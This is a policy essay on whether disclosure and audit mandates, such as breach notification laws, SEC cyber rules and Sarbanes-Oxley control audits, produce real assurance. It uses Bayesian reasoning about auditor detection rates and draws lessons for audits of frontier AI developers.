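# Do Disclosure and Audit Mandates Produce Real Assurance? The Record, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

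## How to tell assurance from box-ticking

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires an organisation to publish or report specified information, usually about a risk that outsiders cannot see. Some governments also require the organisation to hire an outsider to check what it discloses. Such laws now cover company accounts, stolen personal data, the cybersecurity of defense contractors and software that screens job applicants. Illinois has passed such a law for developers of the most capable AI models, who must undergo annual audits from 2028.

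Legislators who write audit mandates want third-party assurance, which is a conclusion about an organisation's claims or conduct reached by an outsider who has examined evidence. The buyers, sellers and users of these conclusions, and the rules that bind them, make up an assurance market. A legislature can quickly create demand in that market by requiring thousands of companies to buy audits, but it has much less power over the quality of those audits. A company can therefore file every form and pass every check without becoming any less dangerous.

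### Disclosure, self-certification, attestation, audit, certification

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that people who write about AI policy often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Accountants and standards bodies use the terms more carefully, though they do not always agree with each other.

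Disclosure is the easiest requirement for a company to meet. A company that publishes its safety policy has disclosed something, even if the policy is poor and nobody has checked whether staff follow it. In self-certification, the company also declares that it meets a specified requirement. That declaration carries more weight than a marketing claim because an official may later prove it false and punish the company, but no outsider has yet examined any evidence.

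In an attestation, management makes a statement, for example that its controls worked on the last day of the year, and an outside auditor examines evidence and signs an opinion on that statement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international rulebook for assurance on matters other than past financial results, distinguishes attestation, in which management does the measuring and the auditor checks it, from a "direct engagement", in which the auditor takes the measurements and reports them. Standards bodies use the word more broadly. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry taken from the international vocabulary of conformity assessment, also counts a company's own declaration as attestation. The accounting sense is the useful one for judging mandates because it always involves an outsider.

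"Audit" is the most loosely used of these words. In its strictest sense, it means that an outsider systematically examines evidence against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing establishes characteristics of a thing and can support an attestation, but does not include one. A model evaluation, meaning a test of what an AI model can or tends to do, is therefore narrower than an audit, which also examines the company's practices. The IAASB excludes consulting from assurance, along with "agreed-upon procedures", in which an accountant carries out a set list of steps and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion from them. A legislature can still call such procedures an audit.

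Certification reduces the conclusion of an assessment to a certificate. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Certificates appeal to buyers mainly because they can act on one without reading a report, but the assurance it gives depends on what the requirements cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord. It cannot support confidence in the pot's electrical safety because it leaves out the heating element, so a correctly certified pot could still shock its owner.

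Auditors also offer two levels of assurance, which differ in how thoroughly they check. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to cut the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low" level, then states a positive opinion that the information is fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states only that nothing has come to light to suggest the information is materially wrong. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, notes that the risk never falls to zero, so neither level provides certainty.

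Limited assurance, the lower grade, also covers a wide range of work. In *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, FRAS Canada, which supports the country's accounting and auditing standard-setters, explains that reasonable assurance takes work similar to a financial audit. It says limited assurance ranges from just above a minimum that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore state their conclusions in the same words even if one took much more work. A law that requires "assurance" without naming the grade leaves the decision that most affects the cost to the people who pay for it.

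The label "independent" is also weak evidence of real assurance. Bogen treats independence as a scale, based on who controls which systems the assessor may see, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings becomes public. Even an outside firm ranks low on that scale if it examines only what the client selects and publishes only what the client approves.

### What a clean report is worth

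Suppose an auditor reports no problem. How likely is it that a problem exists anyway? The answer depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of organisations that have the problem;
- *d*, the detection rate, the share of real problems that the auditor both finds and reports;
- *f*, the false alarm rate, the share of sound organisations that the auditor reports as having a problem.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

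**chance of a problem despite a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

The top line counts the bad organisations that slip through. The bottom line counts everyone who receives a clean report, deserving or not.

If 20 of 100 organisations have the problem (*p* = 0.20) and an auditor wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones (*f* = 0.05), 76 of the 80 sound organisations get clean reports. The number of clean reports among the other 20 depends on how often the auditor detects the problem.

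| Detection rate | Problems reported | Problems missed | Clean reports | Chance of a problem despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 2 | 78 | 2.6% |
| 0.30 | 6 | 14 | 90 | 15.6% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 95 | 20% |

A reader who knew only the base rate would put the chance of a problem at 20%. A clean report from the strong auditor cuts that to about 2.5%, while one from the weak auditor lowers it by less than five percentage points. The auditor in the last row flags bad organisations exactly as often as sound ones, so its clean report doesn't change the estimate. In general, a clean report multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which equals one when *d* equals *f*.

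An adverse report is more informative than a clean one. The auditor with a detection rate of 0.30 issues ten adverse reports, six of them correct, so an adverse report raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 60%. An auditor's rare objections can therefore be well worth heeding even when its clean reports are close to worthless. Mandates mostly produce clean reports, so the number to ask about is the detection rate, *d*.

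The detection rate is also hard to measure. A good record among audited companies is not enough to infer it. If only 2% of organisations had the problem to begin with, the weak auditor's clean reports would be right about 98.5% of the time, almost entirely because the problem was rare. The pass rate is not enough either, since a high one could mean that the companies are sound or that the auditors are lax. It helps to do a backcheck, which is a second, independent measurement of something the auditor has already measured. Financial auditing is one field where researchers have estimated detection rates.

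The IAASB's standards define "engagement risk" as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, which is close to 1 − *d*. They set no figure for it, leaving the acceptable level to the circumstances and the auditor's judgment. Also, *d* counts only problems that the auditor both finds and reports, and a skilled auditor whose client can replace it may find a problem but be unwilling to report it.

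The formula treats a problem as present or absent, though real problems vary in severity, and it treats *p* as fixed, though the prospect of an audit may change it.

### The economists' case for making companies tell

Economists have good reason to expect disclosure and certification to work when buyers cannot see quality. Suppose buyers value a secure product at $100 and an insecure one at $40, and one product in five is insecure. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, $88. If a secure product costs $92 to make, its makers lose money on every sale and leave the market. Buyers notice, the price falls to $40, and only insecure products remain, even though buyers would have paid $100 for a secure one. George Akerlof made this argument famous in 1970, using the example of used cars.

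A credible certificate can keep secure producers in the market. With the strong auditor from the table, a product with a clean report is worth about $98 to buyers, which covers the cost of making it securely and leaves something for the audit fee. Producers and buyers both gain, without a ban. With the weak auditor, the same product is worth about $91, less than it costs to make, so secure producers still leave. The case for certification therefore holds only above some level of detection, below which the parties pay for audits and still get the bad market.

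In theory, companies might disclose their quality without a law requiring it. If buyers take silence as a bad sign, the best company has a reason to reveal its quality, then the next best has a reason to distinguish itself from those still silent, and so on. This process stalls when buyers don't notice silence, when disclosure is expensive, or when nobody can verify what a company claims. A mandate can require companies to disclose, and an audit can verify their claims.

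Carnahan and Phelps argue that conformity assessment passes information through a market, and that this information is only as good as the standard applied and the assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made a similar case for AI in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), which distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People can err by trusting an unsafe system, or by avoiding a safe one and losing its benefits. Assurance is useful when it corrects both errors, but an uninformative certificate that everyone believes makes the first worse.

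The economic case is weakest where it assumes that the person who buys the product bears the harm. A software customer has much more reason to care whether the product crashes than whether it injures a stranger. If the harm falls on strangers, the customer may be content with the cheapest certificate that satisfies the law. Someone else, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or a court, then has to read that certificate critically.

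### From the law to the conduct

A mandate reduces a risk through assurance only if every step in a process succeeds. The law must create a duty, and the organisations under that duty must seek someone to check them. Competent checkers must exist, have time, and do the work well. Somebody must then act on the results, and the organisations must change what they do. Any of these steps can fail, and each failure leaves different evidence.

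| Link | What an observer would see if it failed |
|---|---|
| Duty | Far fewer filings than organisations that the law was meant to reach, and no penalties for the absentees |
| Demand for checking | Companies disclose but buy no check, or shop for the quickest and cheapest one |
| Supply of checkers | Long queues, rising fees, postponed deadlines, or new firms with no background in the subject |
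| Quality of the check | Backchecks contradict the auditors; serious failures at organisations that have just received clean reports |
| Use of the result | Prices, contracts, insurance terms and inspections look the same after good and bad reports |
| Change in conduct | More policies and more compliance staff, with no fall in the problem itself |

Most plans begin with generating demand, which CDEI puts first among its six priorities for building an AI assurance market. But a legal duty creates demand for a certificate, and a company that only needs the certificate doesn't particularly want an auditor who finds problems.

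Assurance providers are easier to count than to evaluate. CDEI cites research that found 890 data assurance firms in the UK, with 30,000 staff. This shows that an industry can grow around a need, but it is little evidence of how often those firms detect problems. The IAASB separates skill in assurance (planning, gathering and weighing evidence, reporting) from expertise in the subject under examination. An accountancy firm may be strong in assurance and a research laboratory in the subject, but a new mandate requires both, often within a year or two.

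A report can also be highly informative and change nothing, because the regulator doesn't act on it or because customers have no alternative supplier. In the example above, an auditor with a detection rate of 0.90 identifies 18 of the 20 troubled organisations, but the public is no safer if nobody acts on the adverse reports. Bogen finds the same gap in proposals for AI. Nearly all presume that an assessment will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it finds, but they differ sharply on how.

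### Compliance theater

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a rule's formal requirements but neither informs outsiders much about the risk nor changes it much. Activity can fit this definition even if the people involved are entirely sincere.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of how sincere people end up ticking boxes. It argues that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly to coordinate work and partly because respectable organisations are expected to have them. The expected structure brings legitimacy and money whether or not it improves the work. It also tends to fit the work badly, because general rules have to be applied to particular cases, and close inspection would only expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore "decouple" the two, keeping the formal structure on display while staff do the job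 informally. Inspection and evaluation become ceremonies, as in the paper's example of hospitals that count treatments and try to ignore cure rates.

Their theory also predicts that this should happen most where outsiders struggle to appraise the output, because organisations there depend more on looking right. Customers and governments can inspect a car and show that it is defective, but they cannot easily do that with a high school graduate. This is a problem for audit mandates, because legislators impose them precisely when outsiders cannot appraise the output. Yet Meyer and Rowan did not claim that decoupled organisations do bad work. Staff who keep up the façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. A company with a ceremonial safety department may still employ careful engineers, so the department is poor evidence of whether the company works carefully.

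In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, asked why inspection has multiplied if organisations shelter their work from it. From the early 1980s, Britain and North America added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to the financial kind. Power traced the growth to political demands for accountability and argued that those demands exceeded what audits can deliver. In his account, organisations learn to produce whatever an auditor can check, and the checks go smoothly without bringing the auditor much closer to the work. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* disputes this account but acknowledges how widely Power's phrases have spread. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers his critics with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes an organisation, and suggests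 that researchers study small internal routines.

Almost every American company has an antidiscrimination policy, yet discrimination persists. In *Working Law*, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman (2016) argues that this is partly because civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, so managers decide what compliance means and often settle on largely symbolic policies. Judges then accept those policies as signs of fair treatment, so the companies in effect help write the standard that courts hold them to.

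*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) supports that last step with a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly took the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and antiharassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred to these structures most when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory depended on something the judge could not observe. In terms of the clean-report formula, the judges treated a policy manual as a clean report without asking about *d*.

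Checking can be useful even where quality is hard to see. In the same field of law, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which government officials examine an employer's practices. It found that the reviews appeared better able to produce lasting change, though the effect depended on the regulatory climate. People who expect an examiner tidy up, and some of the tidying is real: they find missing records, close old accounts and assign responsibility for neglected work. Suppose the prospect of an audit halved the share of troubled organisations in the earlier example, from 20% to 10%, while the auditor remained no better than chance. Readers would still learn nothing from a clean report beyond the base rate, but the base rate would be 10%. The law requiring the audit would be fairly good even though the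 audit itself was poor. However, the reviewers in Kalev and Dobbin's study worked for the government, and the employers under review did not choose or pay them.

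## Data breach notification, a disclosure duty without an auditor

Data breach notification laws require a company that loses control of personal data to tell the people affected, and often a regulator, but do not require it to let an outsider inspect its security before or after the breach. The laws are therefore a good test of what publicity can do by itself, and of whether companies will buy outside checks that no statute requires.

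Publicity is supposed to make breaches expensive for the companies that suffer them. A company that has to write to a million customers pays for the letters, answers angry calls, loses some business and may face a lawsuit. Its managers, and managers elsewhere who read the news, spend more on security to avoid the same outcome. Business customers and insurers then start asking companies for proof of their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the threat to reputation and sales as the main mechanism behind these laws, and adds that whether they work is "far from settled".

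*Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) analyses a company's decision about security spending using the economics of accident law, which studies how liability for harm affects the care people take. A hypothetical company has a 10% chance of a breach each year and could halve it by spending $300,000 a year. A breach would cost the company $2 million and its customers $8 million. The spending would be worthwhile overall because it would save the company and its customers an expected $500,000 a year, but the company doesn't spend because its own share of the savings would be only $100,000. A notification law changes that decision only if publicity adds at least $4 million to the company's cost of a breach. If half of all breaches never come to light, publicity has to add at least $8 million to the cost of each one that does.

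The company can also cut its expected costs by making discovery of a breach less likely. A duty to report the breaches it knows about gives it no reason to look for others.

### From California to the SEC

California passed the first of these laws in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It applies to any business that holds unencrypted personal data on Californians, wherever the business is. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After protests from other states, it wrote to more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures then copied California, and by 2018 all 50 states had such a law.

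Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* notes that some states also require notice to regulators or credit agencies, and that states differ on who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify. Where a threshold applies, the company usually makes the first judgment about whether its own breach meets it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. It must document every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions. Laws on AI incidents have since adopted similar deadlines.

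The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), also requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. A company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. That decision may come well after the attack, though the rule forbids unreasonable delay. A companion rule requires an annual description of how the company manages cyber risk, and no auditor gives an opinion on either disclosure.

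Companies filed cautiously at first, and some used the mandatory item for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to stop. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the first year by the law firm Debevoise, found that companies then moved such incidents to a voluntary item. Over the next two years, according to the firm's tracker, 29 companies made mandatory filings and 50 made voluntary ones. Both numbers are small for a market with thousands of listed companies, perhaps because few attacks matter to investors or because companies are slow to call an attack material. Investors cannot tell which, because nobody outside the company routinely reviews the decision.

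The annual descriptions look more like compliance theater. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups, reports "notable convergence" in how companies describe their frameworks, committees and reporting lines. It suggests that companies copy their peers and may even adopt internal processes to fit the disclosure requirements. The groups want the SEC to repeal the rule, so they have a motive to call the disclosures useless, but Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupled organisations would predict the same pattern.

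The same groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop the incident rule too. They argue that a filing signals that a company is vulnerable and gives extortionists leverage, and they cite a ransomware gang that reported its own victim to the SEC. In American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out in reply that a filing need not reveal how the attackers got in. One of the groups answers that AI systems could monitor the filings and automatically probe each company that appears there. The article counters with two assessments of AI-assisted hacking from 2024 and January 2025, which are too old to settle what current models can do. The leverage argument seems stronger, since it needs no assumptions about AI and a four-day deadline can easily fall during ransom talks.

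The SEC's cyber incident disclosure rule was still in force in late 2026. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists the main proposals up to 1 September, which include full repeal of the SEC's climate disclosure rules but nothing on cyber incidents. A broader overhaul of company disclosure, which could include the cyber rule, was still to come.

### Effects on identity theft and security

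States adopted their laws in different years, so researchers can compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes over the same period in states that had not. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

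Corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts. If the 6.1% reduction applies only to those thefts, the laws prevented about 2% of all known identity theft. Identity theft cost Americans $56 billion in 2005, and 2% of that is more than $1 billion a year. The estimate is fragile, though. The paper's 2008 draft, which covered fewer years, reported no significant effect.

Later studies disagree with one another. Kesari also used FTC reports, but compared each state with a mix of other states weighted to resemble it before its law took effect, and concluded that differences between the laws matter. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. But another comparison of the state laws adopted between 2003 and 2018 did not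 find a decrease in the number or size of breaches, or a longer-term decrease in the misuse of stolen data.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers count breaches. They mostly learn of breaches from company disclosures, and a notification law changes how many companies disclose. *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior* (Guo and Fluharty, 2024) starts from the observation that the laws increased the number of disclosed incidents. A law could therefore reduce actual breaches while increasing recorded ones. If companies responded by hiding more breaches, the recorded number could also fall without any drop in the actual number.

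Direct measures of security avoid this problem. Outsiders can often tell which version of web server software a company runs from the server's replies. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used such data to track when 213,810 companies updated their software before and after California's law. Companies under the law moved to newer software, but the effect was modest. The true effect might be somewhat larger, because the law also covered companies outside California that had Californian customers, and any of these in the comparison group would shrink the measured difference. However, updating web server software promptly is only a small part of security, and one of the easiest.

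Other evidence suggests that managers took the laws seriously. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix IT-related weaknesses in their internal controls. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found more cybersecurity investment and a lower cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for bearing a company's risk. The cost of equity fell less at companies that had already acted on cyber risk, as one would expect if real improvements caused the fall.

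Managers also prepared to pay for breaches. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after the laws passed, and that companies that suffered breaches cut investment. Holding cash helps a company survive a breach but does nothing to prevent one. The evidence suggests that notification laws improved security, probably modestly, and no study shows a large improvement.

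### Investors and hidden attacks

Disclosing a hack poses only a mild threat to a company's share price. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that share prices drop and trading rises only briefly when a company first discloses a hack. The effects on the company's own policies lasted for up to five years, so a hack apparently influences managers for longer than it affects the share price.

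Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered. The study estimated that managers tend to disclose only once investors think there is a 40% chance of an attack.

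Disclosure costs 0.7% and exposure costs 3.6%, but the withheld attacks were probably worse to begin with, so the gap doesn't establish that firms lose less by disclosing. The study interprets the gap as a sign that managers hide the severe attacks. At those costs, hiding an attack would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 19%. If disclosing a severe attack would have cost 3%, hiding it would pay as long as the chance of exposure was below about 83%. The sample also contains only the hidden attacks that somebody eventually found.

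A clear legal duty does seem to change behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied share trading by managers who knew of an undisclosed attack. Managers were inclined to trade on that knowledge when disclosure was at their discretion, but were less likely to do so before disclosing when state law plainly required a report. This supports state laws with a definite trigger and is a reason for concern about the SEC's rule, under which the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company decides that an incident is material.

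### The market that grew up around breaches

Notification laws created demand for outside forensic firms. A company has to know whose data it lost before it can notify them, and it often hires one of these firms to find out. The firm examines logs and infected machines to establish how the attackers got in and what they took. But its findings are for the company's own use. The law does not require the firm to reach a conclusion about the company's security, or to share one with anyone else.

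Most demand for proof of security came from outside the notification laws, notably from the card networks. Visa started a security programme for merchants in 2001, before California passed its notification law, and the big card networks agreed on a common standard in 2004. Their contracts require the largest merchants to undergo a yearly assessment. A merchant that loses card data may also have to hire a forensic firm from an approved list, and that firm reports to the networks. The networks and their banks had their own reason to demand proof, since card fraud cost them money whether or not anyone told the cardholder.

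Business customers also began to require security reports from suppliers, commonly a "SOC 2" report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. News of breaches presumably made customers want these reports more, but the requirement comes from contracts rather than notification law. The value of the reports depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. European data protection law requires breach notification and also requires companies that process data for others to let those customers audit them.

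Notification laws gave insurers something definite to sell, because letters, call centres and credit monitoring are costs that an insurer can estimate and cover. Insurers pay when security fails, so they could in principle have become demanding inspectors, but many relied on questionnaires that ask whether the applicant keeps backups or requires a second proof of identity at login. A signed questionnaire is self-certification, and the insurer may not check the answers until after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company, alleging that the company had said it used such login checks when it mostly did not. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

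Insurers can make companies more reluctant to disclose. In their 2025 petition, CFO Dive reported, the banking groups warned that an insurer might treat an early SEC filing as evidence that the company already knew of the risk, and refuse to pay. They described only a possibility, so the petition is weak evidence of how often this happens.

| Outside check | Main source of the demand | Who usually sees the findings |
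|---|---|---|
| Forensic investigation after a breach | Notification laws and the threat of lawsuits | The company and its lawyers |
| Investigation of stolen card data | Card-network contracts | The card networks and banks |
| Insurance questionnaire | The insurer's need to set a price | The insurer, which often relies on the company's own answers |
| Security report for customers | Customers' contracts | Customers, often under a promise of confidentiality |

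Publicity could still lead to an audit by alerting a regulator. In 2006 ChoicePoint settled with the FTC for $15 million and accepted an order to have an independent professional audit its security every two years until 2026. The notification law helped expose the case, but the audits came from an enforcement order that applied only to ChoicePoint.

### Lawyers and the missing forensic report

A forensic report would be the best available evidence of what went wrong at a company, but it would also help customers who sue. American companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the forensic firm, hoping its work will count as part of their legal defence. Two doctrines can then keep it from plaintiffs: attorney-client privilege, which protects communications made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

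Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in breach response for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that this arrangement damages the investigation. Lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend security improvements. They also restrict direct contact between the firm and the client's staff, and limit who inside the company may read the findings. Sometimes they ask for no written report at all. The people repairing the network may therefore never see a full account of how it failed, and insurers struggle to learn which precautions work.

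The legal tests encourage this behaviour. Courts decide whether an investigation served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one. Schwarcz and colleagues list the factors courts weigh, including who hired, supervised and paid the forensic firm, what the report contains, and who received it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its 2019 breach. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for similar work, and had shared the report with dozens of employees, four regulators and its accountant. The decision gives lawyers a reason to advise clients to share such reports with fewer people.

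After thieves stole card data from its stores in 2013, Target ran two investigations, one for the card networks and another for its lawyers. In 2015 a court largely protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure. The card networks got a report because their contracts entitled them to one, but the customers whose card data was stolen had no such contract.

Companies can fairly argue that an investigator who knows every sentence may appear in a lawsuit will write less, and that a company might decide not to investigate thoroughly at all. But that is a reason to protect candid reports in court, and the present practice often prevents them from being written. An investigator who finds the security flaw and tells only the lawyer adds nothing to the detection rate. Notification probably makes this worse, because customers who learn of a breach from the letter also learn that they may have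 someone to sue.

### Notification as a warning

Defenders of these laws can reply that nobody promised an assurance market. California's legislators wanted victims to hear about breaches quickly so that they could limit the damage, and a warning can help them do that even if the company never improves its security. In the earlier example, a breach has a 10% chance of happening each year and costs customers $8 million. If a prompt letter helped customers avoid a quarter of that loss, it would save them an expected $200,000 a year, before the cost of the letters.

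This is a good reply, and it fits the best-known result, a 6.1% fall in identity theft. That fall could have come from better security, from customers who froze their credit and watched their accounts, or from both. The study of identity theft rates cannot easily separate the two causes. The later finding of no lasting fall in data misuse is evidence against both.

How much a warning helps also depends on what was stolen. A customer can replace a card or change a password in minutes, but a Social Security number is very hard to change, and little can be done about a stolen medical history. A letter that arrives months after the theft may be too late even for the card. Notices should therefore be faster and more specific, which a legislature can require without creating a profession of auditors. Someone would still have to catch the companies that send no notice, and most of these laws leave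 that to journalists, security researchers, the criminals themselves and a regulator who may have no reason to look.

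## Auditor attestation of financial controls

American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Despite this requirement, Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in partnerships run by its finance chief, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for years while also earning consulting fees from Enron. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had lost nearly all its clients and staff. Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which turned losses into reported profits.

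The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, set up a regulator for auditors. Section 404 of the Act extended the required checks beyond a company's accounts to its internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch errors in those accounts. For example, a company might require two signatures on large payments or compare its ledger with the bank's records every month. WorldCom's accountants had moved billions of dollars between accounts without supporting documents, which good controls are supposed to prevent.

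Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the auditor who checks the accounts to examine the controls too and give an opinion on them. Management's assessment alone is a self-certification, and the auditor's opinion adds reasonable assurance. Neither management nor the auditor may call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go uncaught.

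Larger companies have needed the auditor's opinion since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010, and later changes exempted more. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, sets out the current rules, which depend mainly on a company's public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold).

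| Company | Auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|
| Float under $75 million | Not required |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue under $100 million | Not required |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required |
| Newly listed "emerging growth company", revenue under $1.235 billion | Not required for up to five years, unless its float reaches $700 million |

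Every company in the table must still publish management's own assessment.

### One audit, step by step

A hypothetical machinery maker has sales of $400 million and a pre-tax profit of $20 million. Its auditor first decides how large an error would matter to investors. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is $1 million.

The auditor then asks which accounts could be wrong by that much, and how. The cash balance is easy to confirm with the bank. Sales are riskier, because managers whose bonuses depend on sales may be tempted to count January's deliveries in December. The auditor also considers company-wide conditions, such as whether the directors question management and who can alter the ledger.

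The auditor follows a single sale from the customer's order to the ledger, asking employees at each stage what they do, to see where an error could enter. The auditor then chooses which controls to test. Suppose clerks match every invoice to a shipping record before the company counts the sale, and a finance manager reviews all large sales in the last two weeks of the year. The auditor tests these two controls and leaves out others that guard against the same error.

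Each control must pass tests of both design and operation. The manager's review is badly designed if the manager sees only invoices, which do not show when the goods left the warehouse. To test operation, the auditor takes a sample of sales, inspects the documents and repeats the match, since asking the clerks whether they did it is not enough. If the clerks skip the match for 5% of sales, a random sample of 25 still has a 28% chance of including none of the skipped ones (0.95 to the power of 25). A sample of 60 cuts that chance to about 5%, but costs more.

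Suppose three of the 25 sales were never matched. The auditor must then judge how large an error could get through and whether another control would catch it. If the manager's review works, the flaw may be minor. If the review also fails, there is a reasonable possibility of an error above $1 million, and the company has a material weakness even if nobody has yet misstated anything. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, so the auditor cannot report that the controls are mostly effective.

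Published opinions understate what auditors find because they describe the controls on the last day of the financial year. If the auditor reports the skipped matches to management in September, the company can fix the problem, show that the fix works and receive a clean opinion. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, acknowledges that a weakness found and fixed within the year may never appear in the annual report.

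The first standard for auditing financial controls, from 2004, was expensive to follow. According to GAO, the 2007 revision removed procedures that the audit regulator considered unnecessary and brought the standard into line with the SEC's guidance for management. Auditors no longer had to give an opinion on management's assessment of the controls, only on the controls themselves. They were also supposed to focus on the accounts most likely to be wrong and adapt the audit to smaller companies, and they could rely more on work by the company's own staff. The regulator says the standard has not changed since. Studies of the years before 2007 therefore cover audits that took more work than today's.

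### What attestation adds

Companies without an auditor's opinion on their controls report ineffective controls more often than companies with one. The SEC reports that in recent years management found controls ineffective at about 42% of companies below its main size thresholds, 16% of mid-sized companies and 5% of the largest. Smaller companies have fewer accountants and probably have worse controls, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the audit. About a quarter of the companies in the smallest group had reported ineffective controls for four years running, compared with 0.4% of the largest, which suggests that disclosing a weakness often does not lead to a repair.

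Comparing management's conclusions with the auditor's at the same company does not help either. The conclusions almost always agree, because management and the auditor each learn of the weaknesses the other finds before either report comes out.

Researchers have looked instead at restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. *The Benefits of Auditors' Attestation on Internal Control*, a 2014 conference paper, found that attestation significantly reduced the chance of a later restatement and made auditors more likely to catch and correct errors first. Weaknesses reported under 404(b) also predicted restatements, while those that managers disclosed under a separate certification rule added nothing to what was already public. The benefit of attestation is hard to see in the raw rates. According to SEC figures reproduced by GAO, the yearly rate of serious restatements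 from 2014 to 2016 was 2.5% for small exempt companies and 2.7% for mid-sized companies, most of which had to have the audit. Many small exempt companies have little revenue to misstate, which may hide a benefit.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) is the best-known attempt to put a dollar value on the audit. It estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. The estimated costs were $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix unreported weaknesses, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The savings were spread across the shareholders of all exempt companies, while the shareholders of a few companies bore the costs.

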